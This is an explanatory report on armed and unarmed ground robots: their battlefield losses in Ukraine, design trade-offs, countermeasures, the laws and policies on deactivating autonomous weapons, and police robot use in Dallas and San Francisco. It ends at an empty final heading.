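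The danger to ground robots has grown quickly in some places. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, reports that robots near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions and now last three or four. The commander, from the Khartiia unit, blames FPV drones and mines. If every mission is equally dangerous, the chance of losing a robot on each one has risen from about 7 or 8% to between 25 and 33%.

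Kupiansk's loss rate can't be typical. Ukrainian robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. At Kupiansk's new loss rate, Ukraine would have lost at least 6,000 robots that month, but manufacturers delivered only 15,000 in all of 2025. The Lowy Institute mentions a Termit supply robot that made 18 trips in a month. A robot would have had a 21 to 29% chance of surviving that many trips at Kupiansk's old loss rate, and less than a 1% chance at the new one.

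A robot would have had a 21 to 29% chance of surviving that many trips at Kupiansk's old loss rate, and less than 1% at the new one.

Other Ukrainian figures are harder to turn into a rate. The head of Tencore, which makes ground robots, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day, but did not say how many it sent out. An officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions. Some of the robots that failed presumably got stuck or turned back.

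The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) gives monthly counts of Russian losses, which fell from 460 in January to 215 in March and then rose to 511 in August. The increase may only mean that Russia was using more robots. The totals are also uncertain. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that Ukraine's General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The two totals can't both be counts of destroyed robots. The larger one may include robots that Russian crews repaired and sent out again, or count some robots twice.

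Most of these machines probably had no gun. The Insider cites a Ukrainian officer's estimate that 47% of ground-robot missions are for supply and evacuation and about 25% are for engineering. According to Bidochko, only 2% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground-robot missions are for combat. The term "combat robot" is also used for machines that do other work. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s “Raid” Brigade Destroys Russian Combat Robots Before They Reach the Front* is about machines that carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded and scout.

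There is less evidence on armed robots, but it supports the same conclusion. Most last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy finds and destroys them, according to Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields*. Russian drones defeated a Ukrainian assault by 28 armed robots, Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. The Droid TW 12.7 that guarded an intersection for 45 days lasted far longer, but only with regular servicing.

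Tactics also affect how easily robots can be stopped. A commander near Kupiansk told DW that Russian forces were "hunting" his brigade's robots, which it sends out at night. But someone interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* had seen crews use the same supply route for half a year, which makes the robots much easier targets for drone pilots.

### Why the robots are neither fast nor heavily armoured

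Ukrainian ground robots typically reach at most 15 km/h, and a drone flying at 30 metres per second is about seven times as fast. The robots are even slower on bad ground. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot called Bizon took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from about 12 kilometres away, averaging about 2 km/h over the round trip.

Part of the problem is that operators can't see the ground well. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute article, once spent nearly 40 minutes inching a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan. The robot had four cameras, but none clearly showed what its tracks were about to hit.

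A robot can't outrun a drone, but speed still helps by shortening its time in the open. Suppose the enemy has a 20% chance of finding and destroying the robot in each hour of travel. The table shows the robot's chance of completing a 20-kilometre trip, about as long as the longer supply routes Bidochko describes.

| Average speed | Travel time | Chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km/h | 10 hours | 11% |
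| 7 km/h | 2 hours 51 minutes | 53% |
| 15 km/h | 1 hour 20 minutes | 74% |
| 30 km/h | 40 minutes | 86% |

The 20% figure is made up, and a faster robot might raise more dust and be easier to spot. Still, the table may help explain why the Khartiia commander compared today's robots to "Persian elephants" and asked for "Arabian steeds".

Armour slows a robot down. Stopping an ordinary rifle bullet takes roughly 6 mm of steel, and a square metre of that weighs 47 kilograms, almost as much as an entire Vision 60. Many FPV drones carry anti-tank warheads that can pierce much thicker steel.

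Weight also shortens battery life. A robot's walking time is roughly

T = E / (c × m × g × v),

where E is the energy in the battery, m the robot's mass, g the strength of gravity, v its speed and c a measure of how much energy it wastes. With the same battery and speed, time falls in proportion to mass. The 51-kilogram Vision 60 walks for about three hours, so the formula predicts 2 hours 19 minutes for the 66-kilogram CODiAQ built on it. Skyborne gives 2 hours 15 minutes. The match is partly luck, since computers and sensors use power too. Another 15 kilograms of armour would cut the time to about 1 hour 53 minutes, if the legs could carry it, and would buy a steel panel only 56 centimetres square.

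A tracked robot can carry more armour. The 3rd Assault Brigade's supply robots can carry up to 450 pounds (204 kilograms), enough for more than 4 square metres of the same steel, but then they couldn't carry anything else. Bidochko writes that Ukraine has largely accepted heavier losses in exchange for mobility and quick replacement.

That makes sense for cheap machines. If a $27,500 Droid lasted four missions, each mission would cost about $7,000 in hardware. Armour that added 20% to the price would slow the robot down, and would have to make it last at least 20% longer to pay for itself. At the CODiAQ contract's average of $464,000 per robot, each of four missions would cost about $116,000, so protection would be worth much more.

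*Combat UGVs in Recent Operations* (Böhm, Nohel and Zahradníček, 2026) also concludes that robots near the front should be cheap, repairable and expendable. The ten military practitioners consulted for the paper rated that idea 4.9 out of 5 on average. Only two put direct fire support among the most promising near-term uses. The sample is small, but the practitioners had little obvious reason to play down the technology.

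### Legs, tracks and damage

Legs let a robot climb stairs and step over rubble that would stop wheels or tracks. RAND explains that most ground robots still use wheels or tracks because they are simpler and cheaper and crews can get spare parts. Wheels and tracks sharply limit where these robots can go. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute expects four-legged robots to reach the front before humanoids (Noone, 2026, *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*). The Ukrainian army considers humanoids heavy, expensive and prone to falling over.

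A tracked robot that loses a track can no longer drive normally, but it stays upright and remains a steady base for its gun. A four-legged robot that loses a leg may fall and end up with its gun pointing at the ground or at its own side.

Software can make up for some damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues damaged the legs of a six-legged laboratory robot. The robot found a new way of walking in less than two minutes by trying out gaits it had learned in simulation. A four-legged robot has fewer legs to spare, and the experiment did not test the robot under fire.

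A Ukrainian robot called Maul survived repeated drone strikes and at least one mine blast while bringing back a wounded soldier in an armoured plastic capsule. Bidochko appears to describe the same 64-kilometre rescue, and adds that the Russians had already destroyed six robots sent to fetch the soldier. Judging by the seventh robot alone would make these machines seem much tougher than they are.

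### Microwaves and nets

A high-power microwave weapon sends out an intense burst of radio energy. The target's antennas, wires and circuit boards pick it up, and the resulting currents can reset or burn out its electronics. One burst can affect every machine in the beam, which makes the weapon attractive against swarms. The US Army has bought prototypes of one such system, Leonidas, from the American company Epirus.

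In August 2025 Epirus said that Leonidas had brought down 49 small drones at once in a demonstration in Indiana. Earlier that year, the British government announced that a radio-frequency weapon had defeated more than 100 aerial drones over a series of trials. Epirus has also reported stopping boat motors, but none of these results shows how well the weapons would work on an armed ground robot.

Microwave weapons will probably work less well against ground robots than against drones. A drone whose electronics reset for a second may crash, while a ground robot may just pause and restart. A ground robot can also carry heavier metal shielding, and hills and buildings block the beam. The energy weakens with distance, and a wide beam can damage friendly electronics. The Modern War Institute article proposes putting microwave weapons on ground robots to protect them from drones, so armed robots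 may be as likely to carry these weapons as to be their targets.

Nets can keep out flying drones without stopping ground robots. In February 2026, Russian soldiers in a school in Kupiansk hung nets over every window, which kept Ukrainian drones from flying in. A Ukrainian unit sent ground robots instead. One fired rockets to drive the soldiers away from the windows, and two others carried explosives up to or into the building and blew it up. The unit's commander said at least nine Russians were inside when it collapsed.

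Security forces also use strong nets at checkpoints to tangle car wheels. These might stop a wheeled robot, but they work less well against tracks, and defenders have to know the robot's route in advance. Ordinary obstacles such as trenches may be more useful. The head of a Ukrainian aid foundation told the Lowy Institute that trenches will have to be wider and smoother for ground robots to use them, which implies that many existing trenches already hinder them.

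### A stopped robot can still kill

Anyone who finds a motionless robot should treat it as live. The Bizon near Pokrovsk briefly lost contact after a drone hit it, then carried on with its mission. Someone watching during the interruption might have thought it was disabled.

| What stopped the robot | What may still be dangerous |
|---|---|
| Broken track, wheel or leg | The gun, cameras and radio may all work |
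| Lost radio link | Everything on board may work, and the link may return |
| Flat drive battery | The gun or explosives may have a separate power supply |
| Microwave burst | The electronics may restart, and the explosives remain |
| Drone strike or mine | Damaged ammunition or a damaged battery may explode or catch fire later |

It can be hard to tell what a robot is carrying. In an assault in the Kharkiv region in summer 2025, Ukrainian robots that looked like small garden wagons each carried 66 pounds (30 kilograms) of explosives. One exploded at a Russian trench while operators held the others back and watched. A soldier who mistook one of the waiting robots for a broken supply cart could have walked up to a live bomb in view of its operator.

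The operator may also have other weapons nearby. When one Russian soldier crawled out of the collapsed school in Kupiansk, an exploding drone that had accompanied the robots killed him.

Civilians should keep well away from a stopped robot, warn others and report where it is. They might also face legal trouble for interfering with it. Its own crew can't assume it is safe either. If the blast that stopped it also destroyed its antenna, they can't check remotely whether the gun is still armed. Bomb-disposal teams prefer to send another robot to look first. When Rivero's team in Afghanistan lost contact with its robot, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

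## What the law of war and military rules require

No treaty in force requires an armed ground robot to have an off switch. Treaties do require some mines to become harmless on their own, and a robot that its crew has lost but not disabled poses a similar danger. The law of war also requires people to call off an attack once they learn it would be unlawful, which is hard to do without some way of stopping the weapon. US military policy requires a way to deactivate autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can change that policy. Years of UN talks have not yet produced binding rules.

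### Mines that have to disarm themselves

Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking Chinese fishing boats after the fighting ended. In 1907 governments agreed on Hague Convention VIII, which covers naval mines that explode on contact. The convention requires a freely drifting mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed.

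The one-hour limit resembles a link-loss timer in a robot's software, and the rule for anchored mines resembles a location limit. But an hour would be far too long for a machine gun, since a Droid TW 12.7 can fire all 300 of its rounds in 30 to 40 seconds. The convention also had a large loophole, because countries whose mines didn't yet meet the standard only had to promise to convert them as soon as possible.

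The 1996 mines protocol sets much more exact rules for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter, and for those that soldiers lay by hand outside fenced and guarded areas. At least 90% of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each also needs a backup that makes it stop working when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both features, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

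If an army scatters 1,000 such mines, up to 100 may be live after a month, but only one after four months. If the two features fail independently, the backup may fail in at most 1% of the mines that didn't destroy themselves (10% × 1% = 0.1%).

A treaty on robots could set a time limit and a failure rate in the same way, and testers could check whether a robot met them. To be 95% confident that a stop function fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, they would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. That is more practical for robots than for mines, because testers can reuse a robot but need a new mine after each explosion. The tests would still have to include jamming, damage and flat batteries.

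Neither treaty covers a robot with a gun. The 1996 protocol defines a mine as a munition set off by a person or vehicle being present, nearby or touching it. A robot carrying explosives and set to go off when someone approaches might well meet that definition.

### The duty to call off an attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, contains the main treaty rules on attacks. *Distinction* means attackers may target only enemy fighters and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers also may not target anyone who is clearly surrendering.

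The protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose a commander sets an autonomous robot to fire at armoured vehicles on a road, and a Russian carrier stops beside a farmhouse just as a family comes out. The carrier is still a lawful target, but the expected civilian harm from shooting at it has risen. An operator who sees the family and judges that the harm would be excessive has to stop the robot.

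That comes close to requiring an off switch, but soldiers also lawfully fire artillery shells, which nobody can recall. An autonomous robot differs in how long it can go on attacking. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so the gunners' information is still fairly recent, whereas a robot might open fire three hours after anyone last considered whether it should.

The words "becomes apparent" create another difficulty, because an operator who is asleep or has no video cannot see a reason to stop an attack. Read alone, they would let an army avoid the duty to stop its robot by not watching it. Doing so would probably break two other rules in the protocol, which require attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets and to take constant care to spare civilians.

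It is also unclear what counts as one attack, because the protocol defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". If a robot guards a road for two hours and fires six bursts, a commander might treat the whole two hours as a single attack and make the legal judgments at the start. If each burst is a separate attack, someone arguably has to make those judgments six times, which would defeat much of the purpose of letting the robot choose its targets.

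The law therefore probably allows an army to use a robot that nobody can stop, but only if the commander can foresee what it will attack. A commander might be able to do that for five minutes in an area with no civilians, but running the robot for a whole day on a road that villagers use would be much harder to justify.

Russia, Ukraine and China have joined the protocol, while the United States, Israel and Turkey have not. A 2005 Red Cross study concluded that the duty to cancel binds every country as customary law, but only as far as cancelling is feasible. The US military's law of war manual contains a similar precaution.

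### Reviewing weapons before anyone uses them

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a country that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The result can depend on whether the weapon has a stop function. For example, reviewers might find that a robot can't recognise surrender but that an operator with live video can stop it in time. They could then approve the robot only for use with an operator and a working link, which would make the stop function a condition of lawful use.

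Article 36 is a limited safeguard because each country reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no international body checks the results. Few countries are known to carry out these reviews regularly. The protocol also doesn't specify when a software update changes a weapon enough to require another review. An update that let a remotely operated Droid choose its own targets should clearly require one, but an update that made its target recognition slightly more sensitive might not, even if it led the robot to flag many more civilians as targets.

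The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires legal reviews when the department buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Military officials sometimes describe the directive as requiring a human "in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

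US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets out how officials can approve weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. It doesn't require a "human in the loop", and the phrase does not appear in it. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise hours before the weapon fires.

The directive comes close to requiring an off switch, because operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. The department's AI principles also call for a way to shut down a misbehaving system. However, the directive doesn't specify how quickly deactivation must work or whether it must work from a distance. A key switch on the robot, with instructions for using it, might comply even though an operator 10 kilometres away couldn't reach it.

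The directive's rule on ending engagements that exceed the intended time or area is stricter in one respect: it applies to the weapon itself. A robot assigned to 200 metres of road for two hours needs a clock and a way to determine where it is aiming. If it can't reach anyone when the time is up, it has to stop by itself. This limit works without a radio link, but it doesn't protect someone who surrenders in the first hour.

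Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The table shows how the rules apply to several possible robots.

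| How the robot works | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| An operator aims and fires | Not required |
| An operator picks a target, and software tracks it and times the shot | Not required |
| Software shoots at drones in a sudden or mass attack on a staffed base, while an operator supervises | Not required |
| Software shoots at drones to defend an uncrewed vehicle, while an operator supervises | Not required |
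| Software jams enemy drones without using lethal force | Not required |
| Software shoots at drones and nobody supervises | Required |
| Software chooses people as targets, with or without supervision | Required |

The exemptions mostly reflect the military's argument for fast defensive weapons. A supervised Vision 60 that shot down drones attacking a base could qualify, but using the same software against infantry would require senior approval. Commanders also need that approval to modify an exempt weapon or to use it in a way the exemption doesn't cover.

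Before troops receive a weapon, the officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings or data that could cause it to fail. Later software changes must be tested to confirm that critical safety features still work. Such testing would address the problem with Spot, whose software stop became optional after an update, if testers count the stop as a critical safety feature.

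The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. On a plain reading, the weapon would still need deactivation procedures and a legal review, because other parts of the directive also require them. But senior officials would not check whether the weapon meets those requirements.

The directive also doesn't apply to mines, so the Pentagon's rules on autonomy might not cover a robot that waited beside a road and exploded when someone approached. The 1996 protocol could then apply to it.

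### The revision due in September 2026

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until about 3 September to update the directive. It's unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

Some Democrats feared that the update would weaken human control. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it "easier for you to go to war", and wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking what the department was considering. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update at the Pentagon, was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should codify the human role in decisions to use force.

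Legislation would be harder to undo than a directive, which the department can replace on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep people in charge of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

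NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill repeats this phrase, the vaguest in the directive, without explaining it. A more concrete provision would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Legislators might then learn when a stop function failed, which they can't count on now. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS published its article.

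The new Autonomous Warfare Command could affect how the rules work in practice. Its approved mission is to help the armed forces and industry rapidly build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A memo dated 30 November set targets of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for beginning operations. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act.

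Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has over its own forces and equipment. US Special Operations Command already has such powers, and the directive makes it responsible for testing its autonomous weapons, training operators and arranging legal reviews. If the new command bought its own robots, the Pentagon would presumably give it the same duties. The command would then have to decide whether the robots' stop functions were good enough while under pressure to deliver the robots quickly. Senior officials elsewhere would still review the most sensitive weapons if the current process stays in place.

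### The UN draft

The 1996 mines protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which countries can add rules on particular weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has been discussing these weapons under the convention since 2017. By 18 December 2025, the group had provisionally agreed on the wording in its *Rolling text* (2025).

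Under this text, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a robot that deactivates itself after 24 hours but has no stop button could comply. The text also doesn't define "timely", whereas the mines protocol sets limits in days and failure rates. If a robot is firing a belt-fed machine gun at someone who is surrendering, even the 3.5 seconds an attentive operator might need could be too long.

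Elsewhere the text is stronger. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also says states "should" restrict the weapons to a defined area and to "military objects". Read literally, the limit to objects would exclude people as targets, as the ICRC wants, and would go well beyond American policy. But the text says only "should", and diplomats might argue that "objects" was loose wording.

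The experts kept revising the draft in 2026. In August the ICRC (2026) urged them not to weaken its definition of an autonomous weapon. A September version still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and assurances that only a human could change its targets and mission. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended keeping both.

That definition matters for robots whose autonomy depends on a software setting. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained at its closing session that the definition depended on what a weapon could do, whatever its designers intended. A Droid with software that could select and attack targets by itself would therefore count as autonomous even if its crew always fired it by hand. The test in the US directive depends on whether a weapon has a mode in which it is *intended* to work autonomously. A seller could get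 around the US test more easily by describing such a mode as experimental.

The chair's explanation closely matched US policy on what counts as selecting a target. If soldiers choose a particular formation of tanks and use a weapon that attacks only those tanks, they have selected a specific group of targets. But if they tell the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, it is choosing its own targets. By the same reasoning, a robot ordered to shoot "anyone carrying a rifle" would be choosing its own targets, so it wouldn't be semi-autonomous.

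In early September, 128 countries agreed on the group's final report, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreement didn't make the report law. At the closing session, Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and shouldn't require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

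*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the report as heavily watered down. Løvold favours a treaty, and diplomats who wanted a report everyone could accept might call the same changes necessary compromises. Either way, the December wording on deactivation may have changed.

### Who wants a treaty

The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025. The first passed by 152 votes to 4. The 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, affirms that international law, including human rights law, applies to these weapons. The United States voted against it after supporting the previous two. Another resolution won the support of 163 states in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions put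 political pressure on governments but aren't legally binding.

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough and oppose new binding rules. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel with them. The main American objection is probably that binding rules would limit the country's freedom to decide which weapons and targets are acceptable. An off switch is unlikely to be the main issue, since the Pentagon already requires deactivation procedures and limits on operating time and area.

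China's approach depends much more on whether a weapon can be switched off. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five characteristics. One is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. The others are that it is lethal, operates without any human control during its task, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

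If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, it would affect almost nothing an army would want to buy. A manufacturer could avoid it by adding a stop button, even one that rarely worked under jamming. China could therefore support the ban while continuing to develop armed robots, including ones that choose people as targets.

Supporters of a treaty generally want to ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war and regulate the rest. Many also want to ban weapons that target people. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). In November, halfway through the convention's review conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The counts measure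 slightly different things, so support may not have grown as much as they suggest.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A majority backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to finish within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

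Løvold describes how delegates weakened the proposal. By Thursday evening, they had suggested "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol", the usual term for a binding addition to the convention. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the draft contained neither.

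Delegates finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Channel NewsAsia, this leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. Countries could still use the process to agree on a protocol with a firm rule on deactivation, but Russia or the United States could block it at any stage, and neither has shown much sign of wanting one.

Løvold argues that supporters will now have to seek rules outside the convention. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is a precedent, because governments negotiated it separately. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but it led many other countries to destroy their stocks.

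Supporters could probably write a much stronger rule on stopping robots in the same way, with a time limit and a maximum failure rate. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and they could later leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, have withdrawn from the mine ban since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

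## What governs armed police robots

American police who kill someone with a robot have to meet the same constitutional test as police who fire a pistol. Courts developed that test mostly in cases where officers were close to the person they used force against, but a robot's operator can be far away. The law of war doesn't apply to ordinary policing, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't bind police departments. Rules written for police robots come mainly from states and cities, and few of them mention stopping the robot.

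### The standoff in Dallas

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran, killed five police officers in Dallas at the end of a protest against police shootings. Officers followed a trail of blood into a community college and trapped him around a corner at the end of a second-floor hallway. The fullest public account comes from the local TV station WFAA, which interviewed officers and obtained their body-camera footage. Johnson kept firing, and his rifle rounds went through the plasterboard walls officers were sheltering behind. Investigators later found 118 shell casings in the 13-metre hallway, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

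A police negotiator talked to Johnson for four hours, according to WFAA. CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) reports that the police chief, David Brown, said the talks lasted two hours. Both figures could be right if Brown asked his officers for a plan about halfway through. The officers ruled out a .50-calibre weapon as too dangerous inside the college, and coming through the ceiling as too dangerous for the officers doing it. They also decided against waiting, because Johnson might charge down the hallway at any moment.

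Officers took 15 to 20 minutes to come up with the plan to use a robot. They loaded about a pound (0.45 kilograms) of C-4 explosive onto a 358-kilogram bomb-disposal robot that the department had bought in 2008 for $151,000. Brown approved the plan after asking how much explosive they were using and telling them not to bring the building down, which he said was "the extent of my guidance," according to DW.

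Senior Corporal Jeremy Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway by remote control, watching through its camera. Police had told Johnson that it was carrying a phone. As it came close, Johnson almost lay down in front of it with his rifle up, and Borchardt thought he was expecting officers to attack from behind it. Borchardt pressed the detonator twice, but nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, another officer pushed a backup detonator, and the explosion killed Johnson. Experts told The Texas Tribune that US police had never killed anyone with a robot before.

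People operated the robot remotely and made every decision. Until Borchardt first pressed the detonator, he could call off the attack by not pressing it. After that, nobody could be sure whether the charge had failed or might still go off. If Johnson had thrown away his rifle at that point, officers couldn't have safely walked up to arrest him.

The story about the phone may also cause problems in later standoffs. Police negotiators sometimes use robots to deliver phones, and a suspect who has heard about Dallas has good reason not to let a robot come near.

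Prosecutors there must present every police shooting to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges. In January 2018 the grand jury in this case declined to charge the officers. Its decision didn't settle whether the killing was constitutional, or whether police should use robots this way again. The authorities withheld ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiations (KERA News, 2018), so the public had little evidence to judge by. WFAA requested the investigation file later that year and needed a ruling from the state attorney general to get it. Most of the footage wasn't released until 2021.

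Brown said police "saw no other option", and the mayor called their approach the safest. Critics quoted by The Washington Times (2016) asked why police hadn't used the robot non-lethally. The question is fair, since CNN reported that such robots generally carry a flashbang, a grenade that stuns people with light and noise. But after using one, officers would still have had to cross the hallway to reach a man with a rifle who claimed to have planted bombs, and he might have recovered before they got there.

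### When police may kill

The US Supreme Court's main ruling on police use of force is *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Under it, courts judge whether the force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without hindsight. They consider how serious the crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the person was resisting or fleeing. An earlier ruling, *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), forbids police to shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think the suspect poses a threat of death or serious injury. It also calls for a warning where feasible.

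Judges give officers a lot of leeway because officers often have to make split-second decisions in danger. Both reasons are weaker when police use a robot. An officer approached by a man with a knife may have a second or two to save their own life, but if the man approaches a robot instead, the worst immediate result is a damaged machine. The operator can wait, talk to him through the robot's loudspeaker or back the robot away. To justify killing him, police would have to point to someone else in danger, such as a hostage or officers nearby.

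Police in Dallas could justify deadly force because Johnson had already killed five people and was still shooting at officers in the hallway. Their case would have been much weaker if he had been alone in an empty building with every officer behind solid cover. Distance can also make mistakes more likely. Someone lying down in front of a robot could be taking cover or surrendering, and the camera may not show the operator which.

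Until recently, some federal courts looked only at the moment when an officer perceived a threat when judging police force. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), lower courts had considered just the two seconds before an officer shot a driver. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and told courts to consider everything that led up to the shooting. With a robot, the most important decisions may come long before an operator uses force. A court could now consider the hours of negotiation, the alternatives police rejected and their reasons for sending the robot.

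The US Constitution doesn't generally require police to choose the least harmful option, as long as their choice is reasonable. California law is stricter. Since 2020 it has allowed deadly force only when an officer reasonably believes it is necessary to defend human life, or to catch a dangerous fleeing felon who would otherwise probably kill or seriously injure someone.

International human-rights standards put more weight on alternatives to lethal force. The UN's 1990 *Basic Principles* on police force allow the intentional lethal use of firearms only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The principles aren't a treaty. They mention firearms rather than robots, but it would be odd if police could avoid them by using explosives instead.

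The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar standard to the planning of an operation. In 1995 it ruled on the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army, whom British soldiers had shot in Gibraltar. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed the three were about to set off a bomb. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated their right to life, partly because the authorities hadn't allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

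Under that approach, a court reviewing the Dallas operation would probably have focused less on Borchardt and more on his superiors. It would have asked whether officers could have pulled back to better cover and why the chief gave so little guidance on the explosive. The operation might still have passed review, since Johnson was exceptionally dangerous and the officers had rejected several other plans.

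### San Francisco changes its mind

In 2022 San Francisco tried to write down in advance when police could use a robot to kill. It needed a policy because a new California law, Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), requires local police to get public approval for military-style equipment, including ground robots.

Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, proposed the sentence "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." Mission Local (2022) reported that police crossed it out. Their replacement allowed deadly force when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available to SFPD". Taken literally, the wording compares a risk with an option, and it does not specify whether officers must try other options first.

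The supervisors added a condition about alternatives before approving the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November. Reports differ on what it required. KQED wrote that officers had to use other force or de-escalation tactics "and" conclude that these wouldn't work. Fortune (2022) wrote "or" instead of "and", which would have let police send in the robot after only considering the alternatives.

The San Francisco Police Department ruled out firearms on its robots but said a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building or incapacitate an armed person, according to its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). It had never used its robots that way. Only the chief of police, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations could authorise lethal use. The police chief, William Scott, argued that the city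 needed the option in case of mass violence. The public defender's office objected to letting police "kill community members remotely".

Government Fleet reported that a week later, after a public outcry, the supervisors reversed their decision and sent the policy back to committee. The version that took effect in January 2023 reads "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option", and the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still includes that sentence.

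The ban is narrower than Peskin's original because it covers only deadly force, and police may still use robots to apprehend suspects. The policy also lists two robot-mounted devices for breaking open suspicious packages in the same category as door-breaching tools. It authorises that whole category for situations including encounters with barricaded suspects. This is probably meant to let police get through doors, but the policy would be clearer if it explicitly prohibited aiming these devices at a person.

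### What the rules require

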